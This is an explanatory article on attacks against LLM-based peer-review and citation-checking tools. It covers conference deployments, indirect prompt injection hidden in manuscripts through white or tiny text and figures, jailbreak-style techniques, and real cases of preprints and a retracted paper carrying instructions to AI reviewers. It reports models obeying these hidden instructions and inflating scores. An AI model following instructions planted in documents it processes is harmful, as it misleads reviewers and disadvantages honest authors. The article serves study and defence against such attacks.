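# Adversarial attacks on AI tools used in peer review and citation checking

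## Where AI tools are used in peer review, and who controls what they read

In peer review, researchers judge each other's work before a journal or conference publishes it. Much of the important research in computer science appears at conferences, which review thousands of papers on a fixed calendar. Several of the largest conferences now use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and write text, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some run an LLM themselves to write an additional review or screen submissions. Others offer their reviewers a review assistant, a tool that drafts, improves or scores a review or answers questions about the paper. Other tools, called citation checkers, test whether a paper's references exist, whether the paper describes them correctly and whether they support its claims.

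The people who write the text these tools process usually have a stake in the result and can try to influence it. The best-known method is prompt injection, which is text that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instruction. The injection is indirect when it arrives inside a document or web page that someone other than the attacker gave the model to process. An author can also reword a weak paper in a style that models tend to rate highly, without adding any instructions. A system's attack surface is all the inputs and steps through which an attacker can influence it.

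Conferences adopted these tools mainly because of the volume of submissions. AAAI, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Its committee grew to over 28,000 people, according to Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. However, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, argue that a machine evaluator behaves more repeatably than a human one, which makes it easier for authors to study and adapt to. They rank tools from least to most authority: private feedback to authors, help for reviewers, an official AI review, and then scoring, triage and summaries for decision-makers, which are closest to the decision.

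### Submission, desk checks and assignment

A paper enters the process when its authors upload a PDF and fill in a form. At CHI 2027, the next edition of the main conference on human–computer interaction, the form asks for descriptors of the paper's topic and methods and the names of authors who will review other papers in return. An automated tool checks that these reviewers have valid ORCIDs (identification numbers for researchers) and that there are enough descriptors for matching. The authors then get the tool's report and a short time to fix any problems, according to CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process*. An attacker has little to gain here, since the tool looks only for missing or invalid entries.

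A desk rejection is a rejection by the organisers before full review starts or finishes, for example because a paper names its authors, uses the wrong template or falls outside the conference's scope. CHI 2027 runs an automated tool that flags candidates for desk rejection, and committee members then read the flagged papers and decide. This protects authors from false alarms. It is less effective against missed faults, because a paper that the tool wrongly passes moves on like any other unless someone notices the fault later. An author who wants to deceive the tool therefore only has to avoid being flagged.

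CHI had planned a tool with more authority, which would have assessed each paper's originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity. An associate chair would have read the assessment before deciding whether the paper deserved full review. The conference's process page still includes this step, but Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, list the tool as not used in this year's peer review. They also state that no AI system accepts or rejects a CHI paper. They add that a "human in the loop" is not a sufficient safeguard, because people also have to know what the tool produces, what they should do with it, and what happens when they disagree with it.

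For papers that pass the desk checks, matching software at CHI 2027 compares the descriptors that authors chose with the expertise that reviewers registered, and proposes three candidates for each paper. Submitting authors nominate people for the reviewer pool, so many reviewers have their own papers in the same round. The associate chair may accept the proposed candidates or find others. *Insights Into the Program Committee* (Grootjen and Matviienko, 2026) reports 642 associate chairs, down from 1,109 the year before. Each paper in full review has one associate chair and three external reviewers. Because each chair handles around 15 papers, they may well be inclined to accept the software's candidates.

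Reviewer-matching systems have long used keywords chosen by authors. Match scores at earlier CHI conferences also drew on them, according to CHI 2027's *Finding the Right Reviewers* (2026). At other conferences, reviewers also bid, stating which papers they would like to review, and groups can coordinate their bids. AAAI (2026) told its community that it had received reports, with supporting evidence, of bidding pacts made outside the review platform, apparently so that two authors would review each other's papers. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) links the growing risk of such strategic behaviour to the size of conferences.

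### Reviews, and the tools that reviewers get

Reviewers read the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, and usually give it a rating. The area chair, a senior committee member, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. At CHI, associate chairs do this job, while AAAI divides it between senior programme committee members and area chairs. Three conferences or reviewing services have given reviewers an LLM, and the model receives quite different text in each case.

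At the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an AI system offered reviewers optional suggestions on their draft reports. Wang and colleagues summarise the accompanying randomised experiment, in which 18,946 of 44,831 reports received feedback. Reviewers revised 5,031 of those, or about 27%, and adopted 12,222 suggestions. Evaluators judged the revised reports clearer and more informative. The system did not write official reviews or change scores, so an attacker could have influenced them only through a reviewer, who was free to ignore the advice.

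REVAS, a tool from TU Darmstadt and the university MBZUAI, has even narrower access. It serves ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service of the computational linguistics conferences. A reviewer may paste in the weaknesses section of a draft review, and REVAS comments on qualities such as how specific and verifiable the criticism is. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) states that the tool has no access to the submission, suggests no scores and plays no part in decisions. An author's words can reach it only if a reviewer quotes them. In the March 2026 round, REVAS flagged 209 comments across 120 reviews, and by the tool's own measurements the reviews improved after editing. This is weak evidence, and the editors call for a wider evaluation.

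The experiment at NeurIPS 2026, another large machine-learning conference, involves an LLM much more directly in the review of papers. Reviewers use the LLM through an interface built into OpenReview, the conference's web platform for reviews. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign a participating reviewer to one of three conditions: no assistance, free use of the LLM with minimal guidance, or use with more structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The organisers log all exchanges between reviewers and the LLM, which would let them look for signs of manipulation afterwards, but they mention no safeguard against prompt injection in their description of the experiment. Only papers whose authors consented take part, which is ethically right but also means a would-be attacker knows that an LLM may well be involved in the review.

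### How the AAAI-26 system wrote a review

The most ambitious deployment so far was at AAAI-26, which reviewed papers from August to November 2025. All 22,977 papers that entered full review in the main track received one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or recommendation, alongside at least two human reviews. The system reviewed them all in less than 24 hours for under a dollar per paper. Every stage ran on GPT-5 at its "high" reasoning setting, the most capable model OpenAI offered at the time. Biswas and colleagues describe the process as follows.

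1. The system resampled all images in the PDF to one resolution. It then used olmOCR, a text-recognition model for documents, to convert the paper to markdown, a plain-text format in which equations and tables are easier for a model to read.
2. Five stages examined the paper's story (the problem, the claimed gap and the contribution), its presentation, its evaluations, its correctness and its significance. Each stage received the prompts and results of all the earlier ones.
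3. In the evaluations and correctness stages the model could run Python code to test calculations and code snippets. In the significance stage it could search the web for related work.
4. The model combined the findings into a draft review, criticised the draft against the paper, and revised it.
5. A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, checked the finished reviews for problems, and people inspected the ones it flagged.

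The PDF's text layer still reached GPT-5 after the first step converted the paper to markdown, because the system also passed the original PDF to the later stages. The text layer is the document's machine-readable text. It can differ from what the page shows, so an author can hide an instruction there that a human reader will not notice. OpenAI's models process both the extracted text and the page images of a PDF, as Biswas and colleagues note. Comparing the PDF with the markdown could in principle have exposed text present in only one of them, but the paper reports no such comparison. The model used the two versions as complementary sources, mostly to get the mathematics and tables right.

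The web search exposed the system to text written by people with no role at the conference. The prompt included an instruction to rely on work published at relevant venues and disregard preprints, but such an instruction governs what the model should cite and does not keep the text of other pages out of the search results. Each stage passed its results to the next, so an attacker who misled one stage could affect every later stage.

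AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) told authors beforehand how it would handle hidden prompts. It promises "explicit safeguards", both AI-based and classical, that detect and flag attacks, and tests against known attacks, but it names no method and gives no results. Biswas and colleagues, who wrote after the conference, describe no screening for injected instructions, even in the appendix, which covers the system's workings in detail. The only measure they explicitly connect with injection is withholding the exact prompts so that authors cannot tailor attacks to them. AAAI may have run a filter and kept it quiet for the same reason, but outsiders cannot tell how many submissions carried hidden instructions, how many the safeguards caught, or whether any changed a review.

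The quality check in the last step would have been a poor substitute because the second model never saw the papers. It looked for offensive or biased language, disclosure of the authors' identities, missing sections and policy breaches, so a polite, complete and overly favourable review produced by an attack would have contained nothing for it to flag. The self-critique stage did have the paper, but this also exposed it to any instructions the paper contained. A manual inspection of the outputs for the first 30% of papers, done before the rest went ahead, was more promising, although Biswas and colleagues do not say that the inspectors looked for manipulation.

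They tested how well the system catches scientific errors by using an LLM to insert 783 flaws into papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt given the same task. Two human checkers looked at a sample of 35 flaws and agreed on only 22 as ones that a review should catch. The papers were otherwise honest, so the test doesn't measure how well the system handles papers written to manipulate it.

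Senior programme committee members and area chairs saw the AI review, which had no score, as soon as it existed, and had it when they decided which papers would go on to the second phase. Ordinary reviewers saw it only later. In a voluntary survey, 13.8% of committee respondents agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. Of the 1,434 committee responses about AI reviews, 117 came from senior programme committee members and only 12 from area chairs, so the survey provides little evidence about how AI reviews influenced the people with the most power over the outcome.

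### Author response, discussion and decision

Papers that survived the first phase at AAAI-26 received additional human reviewers. The authors then had a week to respond to all the reviews, including the AI one. The AI reviewer did not update its review after the response. The human reviewers could revise theirs and discussed the paper for another week. Finally, a senior programme committee member wrote a meta-review, the summary of reviews and discussion that justifies the recommended decision, and an area chair made a recommendation.

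A second AI text appeared just before that point. According to AAAI's instructions to reviewers, a model summarised the author responses and the discussion, including the points on which reviews agreed and differed. The summary went only to senior programme committee members and area chairs. It has attracted far less attention than the AI reviews, and none of the survey's questions concerned it. It deserves attention because it gave authors and reviewers a new way to get text into a model's input late in the process, and neither group could see the result and object to it.

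CHI 2027 has announced no AI tool for these stages. Its associate chairs lead the discussion and write the meta-review themselves. Promising papers get four weeks for revision, after which the same chair and reviewers accept or reject them.

### Chatbots that reviewers use on their own

A conference or reviewing service controls every tool described so far. Organisers can choose the model, convert files before the model reads them, keep records and switch the tool off. They can do none of this when a reviewer independently uploads a confidential manuscript to a chatbot. Some venues forbid this. The *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools* for ISCA, a leading computer architecture conference, prohibit any use of LLMs to help with reviews, on confidentiality grounds.

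Private use is nevertheless common. More than half of the researchers in a recent survey said they had used AI tools while reviewing, according to a *Nature* report cited in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). This figure includes anyone who reported some use, so it does not measure the share of reviews that AI wrote. "Use" can mean polishing the grammar of a finished review, which need not expose the model to the manuscript, or asking for a complete verdict on the PDF. People may also under-report a practice that their venue bans.

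No available estimate gives the share of reviews for which a chatbot processed the manuscript, which is the figure that matters most here. Software that detects AI-written text can count suspicious reviews, but it can misclassify a particular text, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), which finds little reason to doubt the overall data from one conference. The article adds that authors have little motive to report an AI-written review that favours them. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions in papers and caught hundreds of reviewers misusing LLMs, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). That number is a minimum because it excludes reviewers whose chatbot did not follow the instruction or who removed the traces.

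A chatbot used outside a venue's workflow can also be lenient when nobody has tampered with the manuscript. Verma and colleagues had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, using the conference's reviewer guidelines. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini accepted nearly all of them, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two thirds. The conference itself accepted less than a quarter. A reviewer who adopts such a verdict makes weak papers more likely to be accepted.

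### Who could attack, and through which input

Authors have the widest access, since nearly every tool that reads a paper processes a file they made. Reviewers control their drafts, discussion posts and the questions they ask an assistant. They may want to help a friend, hold back a competitor or save time. Members of a colluding group can act both as authors who choose descriptors and as reviewers who bid on papers and write reports. Outsiders who control a web page or an entry in a bibliographic database can affect any tool that looks things up, including the citation checkers used in reference screening such as ICLR 2026's. They might want to gain citations for their own work or cast doubt on a rival's.

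The table lists each tool's inputs, with the gains that a dishonest contributor could hope for.

| Tool | What it reads | Who wrote that input | What that person could gain | Who sees the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHI 2027 completeness check | Descriptors, reviewer names and ORCIDs on the form | Authors | Little beyond passing an incomplete form | Authors |
| CHI 2027 desk-reject screening | The submitted paper | Authors | A faulty paper escapes the flag | Committee members who check flagged papers |
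| CHI 2027 matching | Paper descriptors and registered expertise | Authors and reviewers, possibly in collusion | A friendly reviewer, or access to a chosen paper | Associate chair |
| ICLR 2025 feedback tool | At least the draft review | Reviewer | A thin or biased review looks more careful | Reviewer, who decides what to adopt |
| REVAS | The weaknesses section of a draft review | Reviewer | As for the ICLR tool | Reviewer |
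| NeurIPS 2026 assistant | The reviewer's messages and any part of the paper in the conversation | Reviewer and authors | Authors: a kinder review. Reviewer: less work | Reviewer; the organisers keep logs |
| AAAI-26 AI review | The PDF, its markdown version and web search results | Authors, and outsiders with web pages | Authors: praise, or silence about a flaw. Outsiders: citations or influence on judgements of novelty | Senior committee members and area chairs first, reviewers and authors later |
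| AAAI-26 discussion summary | Reviews, author responses and discussion | Reviewers, authors and the AI review system | Their side of a dispute carries more weight | Senior committee members and area chairs only |
| Citation checker | Reference lists and database or web records | Authors and outsiders | False or unsuitable references pass, or sound ones look suspect | Whoever runs the check |
| Private chatbot | Whatever the reviewer pastes or uploads, sometimes the whole paper | Authors and reviewer | Authors: a favourable review under a human's name. Reviewer: less work | Reviewer alone, until the text enters the review |

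## How attacks through a submitted paper differ from jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to get a model to break its safety rules, for instance by explaining how to make a weapon. Attacks on review tools use some of the same techniques, but the attacker is usually an author who never talks to the model and wants it to produce an ordinary review. Most protections against jailbreaks therefore do little to stop these attacks.

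### Why a model follows text in a paper

When a reviewer asks a tool to assess a paper, the model receives at least the operator's standing instructions, the reviewer's request and the paper. Software joins these into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Labels mark where each part begins, but the labels are tokens too, and the model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. Current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

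*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) popularised the name for this attack, although Willison later credited a Twitter user with coining it four months earlier. In the original example, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate into French a text that contained an order to output something else. GPT-3 followed the order, even when the prompt included a warning about such tricks. Willison compared this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for LLMs, but wrote in 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs.

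Goodside's attack was direct because the user typed the hostile text. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, when people mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. They found that text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, even if the text was invisible to the person viewing the page. A manipulated model could also summarise search results wrongly or leave out certain sources.

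David C gives an example similar to peer review, in which a job candidate hides an instruction in their CV telling a recruiter's scoring tool to approve it. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* that authors are limited to this indirect form of injection because they cannot edit the reviewer's prompt. A reviewer, however, could try direct injection against an assistant that a conference provides.

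Developers now train models to give the operator's text more authority than the user's, and to treat retrieved documents as information only. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) give evidence in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* on why this works imperfectly. They trained classifiers to detect, from a model's internal state, who the model takes to be speaking. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, they found that the model represented text that sounded like its own reasoning as reasoning, even when the text was labelled as the user's. They also distinguish between recognising a text's source and memorising known attacks. Memorisation fails when the wording changes, so a review tool that ignores a well-known hidden instruction may still follow a reworded one.

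Reviewing adds its own difficulty, because the paper is supposed to influence the result. A translation tool should translate the text whatever it says, but a review should become more favourable when the paper presents good evidence. Papers about LLMs also often include prompts, so a tool that deleted everything resembling an instruction would damage honest submissions.

### The two attacks compared

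MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, defines a jailbreak in its entry *LLM Jailbreak* as getting a model to override its safety behaviour and produce outputs it is meant to withhold. Willison (2024) complained that people often call this "prompt injection". Willison defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines trusted and untrusted text, and jailbreaking as an attack on the model's own safety filters (definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*).

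The categories overlap. In Ye and colleagues' terms, a user's attempt to get around a rule by imitating the operator's instructions falls into both. In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) adapted 15 jailbreak techniques to attack AI reviewers. The table compares the typical cases.

| | Jailbreak | Attack through a submitted paper |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The model's user | An author, while the user is a reviewer or organiser |
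| Who is harmed | Usually third parties, and the model's provider | The reviewer who trusts the output, competing authors and later readers |
| Output sought | Content the model should withhold | An ordinary-looking review with a higher score or fewer criticisms |
| How failure shows | A refusal, which the attacker sees at once | An honest review, which looks much like a manipulated one |
| Number of tries | As many as the provider tolerates | Usually one per submission, but any number of rehearsals elsewhere |
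| Identification and punishment | The provider may close an account, but nobody may notice misuse of a model on a private computer | Organisers know the authors and hold the file |

Limiting an attacker to one submission protects a conference less than it might seem. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who knows neither the reviewer's prompt nor the model but can guess roughly what both will be. They asked researchers how they would prompt a chatbot for a review, received four quite different answers, and tested the same hidden text with each prompt. With the hidden text, GPT-4o gave 26 rejected papers average scores between 9.66 and 9.92 out of 10, depending on the prompt, compared with about 8 without it. Keeping the exact prompts secret, as AAAI did, would probably not have stopped an attack that works across such different prompts, at least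 on a model as old as GPT-4o.

Rehearsing an attack also lets authors avoid monitoring. David C recommends logging failed attempts because attackers will probably have to refine their methods, but an author can refine an attack on a private account that the conference never sees. Wang and colleagues warn that tests with fixed attacks overestimate how reliable AI reviewers are when authors can query them and adapt their attacks. An attack adjusted in response to a tool's output or a known defence is called an adaptive attack.

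Attacks through submitted papers are much easier to punish than jailbreaks. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR 2026 classifies hidden LLM instructions as research misconduct. The submitted file also provides lasting evidence. Intent can be harder to prove, since some authors hide text to obstruct or expose reviewers who use chatbots. The threat of punishment also does little to deter an author who only rewords a paper, or an outsider who plants a web page.

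### Why safety training misses a favourable review

AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that look for prohibited content. Neither safeguard is designed to block a favourable review, which is harmless, ordinary text. Sahoo and colleagues note that standard jailbreak benchmarks test for generic violations such as hate speech. A model's good results on them are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave as a reviewer.

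Training a model to rank instructions by their source is more relevant, and newer models seem to resist better. When Zhu and colleagues hid an instruction aimed specifically at the rating, GPT-4o-mini gave a perfect 10 to nearly 57% of papers, and the newer GPT-5-mini gave a 10 to 30% of them. Like the other models in this section, both are much older than the strongest models of late 2026, so the figures show what can go wrong rather than how often it happens now.

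A perfect 10 might make someone suspicious, because GPT-5-mini never gave one to a clean paper. A general request for a positive review was less conspicuous. Across 1,441 papers, it raised GPT-5-mini's average score from 6.86 to 7.21 but barely changed the topics of the strengths and weaknesses. An area chair reading one of these reviews would have found normal criticisms and a plausible score. To see the damage, the chair would have to compare the review with the tool's review of the clean paper, which a conference normally doesn't have.

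### Three routes to a better review

An attacker can give the tool an instruction, exploit its biases without any instruction, or corrupt the outside sources it consults. A conference needs to consider all three, because a defence against one may not work against the others.

An instruction has to be somewhere in the material that the model processes. If it is in the paper, organisers can in principle find it by searching the file. David C warns against relying on lists of known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

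An attack that exploits an evaluator's bias contains no instruction to detect. The main example is presentation-only rewriting, in which an author changes a paper's wording and framing but not its methods, data or results. Wang and colleagues point out that a higher score after such rewriting shows that the evaluator is sensitive to presentation, but does not by itself show whether the change was manipulation or clearer writing. Attempts to exploit a bias can also lower scores. Among Sahoo and colleagues' hidden texts, an appeal to expert endorsement lowered the scores from Gemma 3 27B by an average of 3.95 points out of 35, and an appeal to general approval lowered those from Falcon 3 10B by 4.07.

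An attacker can plant text in outside sources when a tool looks things up, as the AAAI-26 system did when it searched the web for related work. The text may contain an instruction, as in Greshake and colleagues' attacks, or false information that the tool may accept as fact, such as a bibliographic record for a paper that doesn't exist. In either case, the submitted PDF can contain nothing malicious.

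### Score shift, success rate and flip rate

Researchers measure the effect of an attack in three main ways, and the results can look very different.

The score shift is the AI's score for the attacked paper minus its score for the clean version. Studies usually report the average shift over all papers, which can hide a few large jumps. For example, ICLR's 2023 scale had no 7, so an average shift of 0.35 could mean that about one paper in six moved from 6 to 8 and the rest did not change.

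The attack success rate is the share of papers on which the attack reaches a stated goal. It is hard to interpret without knowing the goal and which papers were counted. Li and colleagues, who tested 12 models on 898 papers, use three goals: any rise in the score, a rise to 8 or more, and a reduction in criticism. They count only papers with a clean score below 8.

The decision flip rate is the share of papers that the tool would reject when clean but accepts when attacked. It is best calculated over the papers rejected when clean, since the others cannot flip in this direction. Sahoo and colleagues report flip rates of up to 86.26% among eight open-weight models. One technique raised the scores from Mistral Small 22B by an average of 13.95 points out of 35. On their scale, that is enough to move a paper from "reject" at 10 to "weak accept" at 24. Average scores from Qwen 3 30B never moved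 by more than about 2.3 points, and those from GPT-5 hardly moved. However, 30 of the 200 documents were empty conference templates, so these averages don't carry over directly to real submissions.

The measures can give different results. In this invented example, a tool scores five papers from 1 to 10 and recommends acceptance at 6 or above. An attack counts as successful if it raises the score at all.

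| | Clean | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Paper 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Paper 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Paper 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Paper 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Average score shift | | +1.0 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Attack success rate | | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Decision flip rate | | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Attack A has the largest average shift because it raises the scores of very weak papers, which the tool still rejects. Attack C succeeds most often but changes no recommendation. Attack B has the smallest average shift but is the only one that gets a paper accepted, so it should worry an organiser most if the tool's recommendation affects the final decision. If success meant raising a lower score to 8, as in Li and colleagues' stricter test, none of the three attacks would succeed.

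Even a flip is only a change in the tool's own recommendation. None of these experiments shows how many human decisions would have changed.

### How a generous baseline hides or mimics an effect

Many models give high scores to papers that contain no attack, which leaves an attack little room to raise them. In Collu and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4o gave the 26 rejected papers an average of 7.93 before any attack, so the average could rise by at most 2.07 points, to 10. Their strongest attack raised it by 1.86 points, about 90% of the maximum, although that may look small next to results from a stricter model.

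The problem is worse for flip rates. Without any attack, GPT-5-mini scored 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers at or above 5.0, the acceptance threshold that Zhu and colleagues derived. An attack that flipped the remaining 21 papers would have a flip rate of 100% but would change the tool's verdict on only 4.2% of the rejected papers. The tool's leniency would be a far bigger problem for the conference than the attack.

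A useless attack can also look successful if the model gives high scores anyway. Collu and colleagues took a hidden instruction from real preprints and added it to two papers that ICLR had rejected. GPT-4o gave the papers average scores of 8.7 and 8 with the instruction, and 8.3 and 8 without it. With only five reviews per version, the small difference for the first paper could easily be chance.

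The baseline depends on both the model and the prompt. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B scored papers 1.81 points higher on average than human reviewers at ICLR 2025, while GPT-5.4 scored them 0.54 points lower. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-mini gave about 66% of ICLR papers a score of 8 when it had no reference papers for comparison, but only 7% when the prompt told it to be a tough reviewer. A clean score is therefore a proper baseline only if it comes from the same model and prompt. Success rates for different models can also be based on different papers. If a study counts only papers with a clean score below 8, fewer will qualify with a generous model than with a strict one.

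Selecting papers for their low clean scores can also make an attack seem to raise scores, because some of those scores are low by chance and would tend to be higher in a second clean review. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Collu and colleagues instead repeated each combination of paper and prompt ten times in their main experiment. A second set of clean reviews would show directly how much the scores rise without an attack.

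## Hidden instructions in manuscripts

An author can attack an AI reviewer by adding an instruction to the paper and formatting it so that people overlook it. Journalists and researchers have found such instructions in at least 20 papers since mid-2025. Their effect has varied widely in experiments. Instructions copied from real preprints did not measurably change GPT-4o's scores, but a two-sentence instruction raised GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate on 1,000 conference submissions from about half to 100%.

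### How text that nobody sees reaches a model

A PDF stores each character with its position, font, size and colour. White text on a white background and text one point high are stored in the same way as any other text. Software that extracts the text usually drops its colour and size, so the AI model receives a hidden instruction in the same form as the rest of the paper.

Other tools convert each page to an image, so the text-recognition program or image-processing model that reads it works only from what is visible. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, compared the two approaches using a conference template with an instruction in white or tiny type. PyMuPDF, a text-extraction library, extracted both kinds of hidden text. Mistral OCR, a commercial conversion tool, extracted both when given the PDF itself but neither when given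 page images. The chatbot ChatGPT picked up the hidden text, but Google's Gemini did not.

Collu and colleagues got a different result for Gemini. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a PDF contained a word from their hidden text, it answered yes, and some of their attacks on it succeeded. Google may have changed its file conversion between the two tests, or the service may handle some files differently from others. A conference therefore cannot rely on a published test to predict how a reviewer's private chatbot will process a paper.

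A tool that uses both the text layer and page images is as exposed to white text as one that only extracts text. The AAAI-26 system was exposed in this way because it gave GPT-5 both the original PDF and a converted copy. Switching extraction software does not help if the new software also copies every character. Collu and colleagues tried ChatPDF, which runs its own converter before passing the text to OpenAI's models, and their hidden text interfered with its summaries in nearly every trial.

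The position of hidden text matters when a tool truncates long documents. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested tiny white text placed after the conclusions of rejected papers. A reviewing system called LLM-Review usually cut off the conclusion because of its input limit, so the hidden text could be lost too. The researchers then added the text directly to that system's input. This tested the model more fairly, but the result doesn't show what an author could achieve by submitting a PDF.

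### Instructions in figures

Authors can also hide words in a figure. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who looks for problems in published research, found an example in a preprint on SSRN, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026). The type was tiny and the same colour as the graph. Brown searched the PDF for the word "Ignore", then zoomed in on the highlighted text box.

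The search found the words because they were in a text box, which belongs to the text layer. If the author had drawn them into the image, the search would have missed them, and a tool that only extracts text would not have passed them to a model. A model that processes figures as images might still have read them, depending on their size and contrast and the image's resolution. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) examines attacks on multimodal reviewers, which process images as well as text, and defenses against those attacks.

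An organiser who switches from text extraction to page images blocks instructions hidden in white text but may let through instructions placed inside pictures. Collu and colleagues point out that if the tool passes on only the text it recognises in the images, it may also introduce errors and lose the figures.

### The known cases

In July 2025, reporters from Nikkei Asia revealed that they had found hidden instructions in 17 English-language preprints on arXiv, a server widely used by computer scientists, as recounted in Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched again and found 18. Lin sorts them into four types:

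- Ten demanded a positive review. Two of these also told the model not to highlight negatives.
- Three told the model to recommend acceptance and supplied the reasons, such as novelty and rigour.
- Two combined a demand for a positive review with a recommendation to accept.
- Three set out a detailed plan for the review, with major strengths to praise and small, easily fixed weaknesses to mention.

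The detailed plans would be the hardest for an area chair to notice if they worked, because the review would still criticize the paper, but only on minor points.

Lin's count is a minimum, since the searches used phrases such as "positive review" and would have missed other wordings. Collu and colleagues also showed that disguising an instruction to evade keyword searches only modestly reduces its effect on GPT-4o. Lin found no examples on four other preprint servers, including SSRN and medRxiv, or among published papers. One explanation is that the practice had not yet spread beyond computer science, where more authors know how LLMs process documents.

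In October 2026, Taylor & Francis's *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* published a paper containing instructions for AI reviewers to write a positive review and avoid negatives. Its five authors work at Northeast Forestry University in China. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, pointed out the text on LinkedIn (Jones, 2026, *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers*). On 19 November, Times Higher Education reported that the publisher had investigated and retracted the paper for breaching its editorial policies (*AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation*, 2026).

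The authors confirmed that they had added the instruction to a revised version of the manuscript, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), which summarises Retraction Watch's reporting. It was in the data-availability statement, in white, one-point type. A journal that scans only the first submission would have missed it, so journals need to scan every revision too.

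The journal's staff also failed to notice the instruction before publication. Arsel blamed the automation of steps such as final copyediting. Jones describes the phrases as blatant, although white text one point high is hard to see. The journal's typesetting may have removed the formatting that hid them.

Neither 2026 case shows that a hidden instruction changed a decision. Reviewers may have read the Taylor & Francis paper themselves and liked it. The journal version of the preprint that Brown examined lacks the text box. The authors may have removed it before submission, in which case no reviewer received it.

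### The "trap for lazy reviewers" defence

Lin reports that one of the authors caught in July 2025 defended hidden instructions as a way to catch "lazy reviewers" who use AI. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review* (2026) includes a similar defence, that hidden instructions are "basically a sting operation" affecting only reviewers who are not doing their job. Reviewers who read the paper themselves never see the instruction. Authors also have a real grievance, because they can rarely prove that a chatbot wrote a review of their work.

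Lin replies that a genuine trap would use a neutral or plainly absurd instruction, such as to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without benefiting the author. All 18 preprints instead contained instructions that favored their authors. Lin also objects that an author may get a better review if nobody notices the instruction, and can still call it a test if somebody does. Lin therefore argues that the intent to manipulate makes the practice misconduct, even if the instruction has no effect.

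A hidden instruction to praise the paper would also be a poor way to detect AI-written reviews. Human reviewers write favourable reviews too, and many models do so without being told to, so a favourable review doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it. An author who wanted proof would need to ask for something a human reviewer would be very unlikely to write.

Hidden instructions can also harm people who follow the rules. Of the top 100 medical journals, 46% explicitly banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance, according to a 2024 survey that Lin cites. A reviewer who uses a chatbot may therefore be following the rules. At AAAI-26, where the conference itself ran the AI reviewer, an instruction to praise the paper would have targeted the official process and could have put every honest author at a disadvantage.

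The defence is more convincing for neutral instructions, which Collu and colleagues treat as potentially benign. Even then, setting such traps is the job of the conference organisers, not authors, and organisers can do it openly under their own rules, as ICML did in 2026. ICLR 2026's ban on hidden LLM instructions makes it hard for authors to argue that theirs were harmless.

### What makes a hidden instruction work

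The wordings in the July 2025 preprints seem to have been weak. Collu and colleagues put five of them into two rejected papers, asked GPT-4o for reviews with each of their four reviewing prompts, and found no measurable effect on the scores. The hidden text survived file conversion, so GPT-4o received the instructions but did not follow them. In an earlier check on one of these wordings, GPT-4o's output confirmed that the paper contained a hidden instruction.

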